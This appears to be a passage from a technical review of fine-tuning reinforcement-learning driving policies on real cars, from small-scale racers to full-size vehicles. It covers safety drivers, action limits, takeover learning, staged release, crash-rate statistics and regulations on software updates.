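In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) trained a one-tenth-scale car with a camera to lap a course as fast as possible. They first used IQL to train a critic on recordings of a different robot, which people had driven slowly outdoors. They kept only the critic's image-processing layers and froze them. The actor and the rest of the critic started from random weights, so this was only a partial warm start. A person then drove one slow lap of the new course, and half of every training batch came from that lap, as in RLPD.

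During practice, a simple program gave the car its next checkpoint. When the car hit something or got stuck, the program reversed it a short way with random steering, so nobody had to intervene. On a small indoor course with two hairpin bends, the best lap took 10.9 seconds, compared with 17 for the slow lap and 11.1 for a person driving from the car's own camera view. The paper's headline figure is under 20 minutes of practice, but on two of the other courses the car needed about 30 minutes to approach human times.

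The pretraining data and the slow lap both helped. Without pretraining, the median lap on the small course took 20.0 seconds instead of 13.3, although that version also used a different learning algorithm. Without the slow lap, the median was 62.6 seconds, with 12 collisions a lap. A policy trained offline on 15 minutes of expert driving never completed a lap.

Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, came closer to the usual warm start. They cloned a policy from about 83 minutes of human driving along a line on the floor, then fine-tuned it on another one-tenth-scale car, whose camera records changes in brightness instead of ordinary images. The algorithm updated the weights after every step, with no replay buffer, and a penalty pulled them back towards their cloned values. A human operator watched and steered the car back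 whenever it strayed far from the line.

Most of the policies got worse at first, then improved beyond their starting level within ten laps, or roughly six minutes. Lemmel and colleagues attribute the early drop to the critic, which started from random weights. The physical car showed the same problem that simulated robots show when they switch to online training.

They also tested adaptation by adding a constant error of 0.1 radians to the steering, about 19% of its range. In one run the reward per lap fell from 1,901 to −4,854 and then rose to −1,708. The text describes the recovered rewards as comparable to the initial ones, but in all three runs listed, the best lap reward after the change was still far below the reward for the last lap before it.

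Only one of these experiments used a full-size car, which drove on an oval race track. In *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network to predict the car's motion and reward. The pretraining data came from a simple physics model, a racing game and a little driving by the real car, with no road logs. The first 11 minutes of real data came from set manoeuvres, such as circling at different speeds. The car then drove in four stages of eight attempts each, and the data from each stage went into pretraining for the next.

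| Stage | Real data beforehand | Successful attempts | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 minutes | 3 of 8 | none valid |
| 2 | 18 minutes | 5 of 8 | 51.43 s |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 6 of 8 | 50.18 s |
| 4 | 44 minutes | 8 of 8 | 49.55 s |

A conventional controller that plans with a hand-built model of the car took 52.47 seconds. Real driving made up only about 1% of the pretraining data at the last stage, and the simulated data was essential. With real data alone, the car drove erratically and the researchers stopped the run for safety.

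Eight successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because a policy that succeeds 69% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The track also had no other cars, so the experiment did not test the interactions that make up most of the difficulty in traffic.

### Policies trained in simulation and then driven with fixed weights

An early example is *Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021), from the self-driving company Woven Planet. It trained a policy on 100 hours of driving recorded in Palo Alto, using a simulator that replays the logs and shifts the scene to match the policy's own position. The policy drove 32 steps at a time, and the training loss was its distance from the human's path. Because the simulator is differentiable, the computer can calculate directly how a small change in each action would alter the later distance, so the method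 needs no critic.

In simulation, the policy collided or left its lane 260 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 3,091 for plain behaviour cloning. About 100 of these were rear-end collisions, and replayed traffic may have caused many of them. The researchers then installed the policy in a Ford Fusion and drove it on a private test track that was new to the policy, with other road users present. They report these drives as examples, such as stopping at a red light and crossing when it turned green, which show that the system can run on a car but not how often it fails.

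Reinforcement learning policies have since driven full-size vehicles too. *MILER* (2026) describes a policy that learned from a billion simulated samples in 68 hours on one GPU. It then drove two vehicles three times each around a 3 km test track with hairpin bends, obstacles and off-road stretches, and nobody had to intervene. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a policy trained in CARLA drives a full-scale vehicle without training on real roads.

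The technical report *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a policy that starts from random weights rather than a warm start and trains with PPO for 21 hours on 96 GPUs. Recorded logs supply starting scenes and goals, but the policy never imitates the recorded drivers. A small Xiaomi fleet has driven in real traffic with a version trained partly by self-play. Self-play brought little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark, but the engineers chose it for the road because replayed and rule-based cars don't respond to the policy as real drivers do. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), from a research group in Estonia, describes self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, with the aim of eventually driving there.

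*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest thing to a road test of a warm start from logs. It compared two published versions of ReCogDrive, a camera-based planner. The first had only imitated human drivers. The second had continued with reinforcement learning, using its score on the NAVSIM benchmark as the reward, which raised that score from 0.861 to 0.904. Huang and colleagues drove both versions in an electric van, in back-to-back pairs and in random order. The safety driver did not know which version was driving.

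On the main route, 144 m long with a left curve, the safety driver stopped all 12 drives in the first half of the curve because both versions steered towards the inner kerb. The version with reinforcement learning got further in all six pairs, averaging 51.6 m compared with 41.2 m. If the two were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. Both versions completed every drive on a straight route. The road results therefore favoured the same version as the simulation, but a planner that scores 0.904 in the benchmark still could not take an ordinary bend at walking-to-jogging speed (the limit was 4 m/s). Neither version had trained on data from the van, and the van's camera images had to be reshaped to resemble those in the benchmark.

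### Limits on what the policy can do

All these projects restrict the policy in some way. The simplest safeguard is a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when needed. The driver needs time to notice a problem, so projects usually limit speed as well. During a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the van travels 6 m at 4 m/s, but would travel 22.5 m at 15 m/s. *FastRLAP* had no safety driver, but its car was small and the researchers capped its speed at 3.5 m/s indoors and 4.5 m/s outdoors, although the car can reach nearly 30 m/s.

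Another safeguard limits the commands a network can give. DriveRL's network can only output changes in acceleration between −8 and 5 m/s³ and steering rates up to 0.8 radians per second, so even a badly wrong output can't jerk the wheel. But a rule that prevents needless hard braking can also prevent braking that would have avoided a crash. In the running example, a car that closes on a slower one at 4 m/s needs 1 m to match its speed if it can brake at 8 m/s², and 2 m if a rule caps braking at 4 m/s².

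Some researchers add a second controller that can overrule the policy. *ReBound* (2026) describes two such projects with real vehicles. In one, a supervisor based on a model of the car checks the learning policy's actions. In the other, a conventional controller returns the car to its path after it leaves the track. The training data has to record the action the car carried out. If the policy proposes holding speed and the supervisor brakes instead, a critic trained on the proposed action will learn that holding speed was safe.

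To make the planner cautious, Remonda and colleagues subtract λ times the standard deviation of several critics' estimates from the predicted return, much as Selim and colleagues do in offline training. With λ = 1, an action that three critics value at 4, 5 and 6 scores about 4.2, and one that they value at 1, 5 and 9 scores about 1.7, although both average 5. In simulated racing, removing the penalty raised the number of failures from 9 to 20. The penalty only works if the critics disagree where they are wrong, and critics with the same gap in their data can make the same mistake.

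Training can also include an explicit limit on expected harm. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, study the objective

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_{\pi}\;\Big[R(\pi)-\lambda\big(C(\pi)-c\big)\Big]$$

where R is the expected reward, C the expected cost, such as the number of unsafe events, and c the permitted cost. The weight λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it.

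A pretrained policy can do worse than one that starts from random weights, as happened in one simulated robot task. The offline data contained few costly events, so the pretrained cost critic estimated almost no cost for familiar actions, while its offline training had raised its estimates for unfamiliar ones. The policy therefore stayed within the cost limit but hardly explored. Chen, Wei and colleagues fix this by re-estimating both critics on the old data, without the offline penalty, before online training begins. They also adjust λ faster. They tested only in simulation, and the limit applies to the average cost, so individual crashes are still possible.

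### Silent running, staged release and takeovers

A company can test a new policy in shadow mode, where the policy receives live sensor data and computes what it would do while a person or an older system drives. The company then looks at the moments where the policy and the driver disagree. This tests the policy on real sensors and in real traffic without putting anyone at risk, but the test is open-loop, so it never shows a crash that the policy would have caused. The company has to continue the scene in a simulator to find such a crash.

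The next step is a staged release. A few cars get the new policy first, often with safety drivers, and others follow if nothing goes wrong. The four racing stages were similar, except that each one also supplied training data.

Safety drivers' takeovers also provide data that ordinary logs lack, because each one marks a situation that the policy handled badly. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) present TakeVLA, a method for learning from takeovers, in *Learning from Mistakes*. They started from SimLingo, a driving model trained by imitation on 3.1 million simulated frames, and let it drive in the CARLA simulator while an expert ran in shadow mode. The expert took over for 2.5 seconds if the model failed to slow down behind another car, was within one second of a predicted collision, or got stuck in dense traffic.

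The model then learned in two steps. First, it imitated the expert's driving after each takeover. There was no expert action to copy in the one second before a takeover, so for that period it learned to produce a warning in words, such as an instruction to stop, and its driving output depends on that warning. In the second step, it practised with reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the same scenes. Only 20% of the imitation examples came from takeovers, and the rest came from the original data. The model drove worst when it used takeover data alone, which suggests that it forgot some of its ordinary driving.

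After three rounds of about 50,000 takeover samples each, the driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 84.8 to 89.7, and the share of routes completed without a violation rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. In the first round, imitating the takeovers accounted for 1.4 points of the gain, and reinforcement learning accounted for about 0.5.

The expert was a set of rules with perfect information about the simulated traffic, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with human takeovers. People sometimes take over when nothing was about to happen and sometimes react late. A takeover also hides what the policy would have done next, so a critic that treats every takeover as a crash will learn to avoid some safe situations.

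### How much driving is enough evidence?

Crashes are rare, so a safe record over a modest distance proves little. Suppose crashes happen independently at a rate of r per million miles. The chance of driving m million miles without one is

$$P(\text{no crash})=e^{-rm}$$

The probability of driving one million miles without a crash falls to 5% when the crash rate r is ln 20 ≈ 3.0 per million miles. After a million miles without a crash, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the car's crash rate is below about 3 per million miles. A single crash in that distance raises the limit to 4.7.

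The GIGAFLOW paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, or about 1.9 per million miles. To show with the same confidence that a policy does better, a company needs about 1.5 million miles without a crash. Deaths are far rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles, so showing a lower death rate requires about 300 million miles without one. The *MILER* vehicles drove 18 km without intervention, which shows only that interventions happen less than about once every 6 km on that track.

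Updating the policy's weights weakens this evidence because the old policy drove the miles. Suppose a company updates its policy every 250,000 miles and four versions in a row have no crash. Over the combined million miles, the upper limit on the four versions' average rate is 3 crashes per million miles. The limit for each version alone is 12 per million, and the fifth version has no record yet.

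Even a small update can make a vehicle much less safe. Suppose the new version drives exactly like the old one on 99% of miles but crashes once every 5,000 miles on the other 1%. That adds two crashes per million miles, which is more than the entire human rate. The old version's driving record therefore helps only if the company can find the situations in which the behaviour changed and test those separately.

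A staged release catches large mistakes much sooner than small ones. If 100 cars each drive 100 miles a day, a version with 10 crashes per million miles will average three crashes a month, and the chance of seeing none in a month is 5%. But the difference between 2.0 and 1.8 crashes per million miles would reach two standard errors only after about 380 million miles with each version.

Comparing two versions on the same route needs less driving, but six pairs of runs were still too few for Huang and colleagues to reach a decision. The policy with reinforcement learning got further in all six, by an average of 7% of the route. However, their decision rule requires at least ten pairs and depends on the size of the gain as well as on which version got further. After six pairs, the possible gain still ranged from −50% to +57% of the route. When the result is inconclusive, they go back to the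 old version by default.

Simulation can provide far more pairs, but Huang and colleagues show that the choice of test scenes matters. They retrained a planner repeatedly and tested each new version on the scenes used for evaluation during training and on scenes from Boston, which the training never used. In one set of runs, the first versions scored about 0.05 higher on the familiar scenes and 0.08 to 0.11 lower in Boston. Even with a perfectly accurate score on the familiar scenes, developers would have approved 8 of 15 updates, although all of them did worse in Boston.

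Their remedy is to keep the Boston scenes out of training and accept an update only when a statistical test on those scenes confirms a gain. On 76 pairs of policies with a known difference, the test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 real losses. The scores in that experiment are simulated, so the test can catch an update that works only on scenes seen in training, but not a fault that the simulator fails to reproduce.

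### What regulators require when the software changes

Rules on software updates mostly govern the company's process and do not set a required test mileage. In the European Union, Japan and other places that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, the main rule is UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021. It counts a change of configuration parameters as a software update, so new network weights should count too. A manufacturer must keep an audited system for managing updates, record which software version each approved vehicle runs, and assess before release whether an update affects an approved system or adds a function. If an update changes something the approval covers, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. The vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software or to a safe state if installation fails, but this requirement does not cover an update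 that installs correctly and makes the vehicle drive worse.

The United States has relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, without federal approval of each update. Its road safety agency, the NHTSA, acts afterwards, using recalls and the crash reports it has required since 2021. A company can often carry out a recall with another software update. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits to test and deploy driverless cars.
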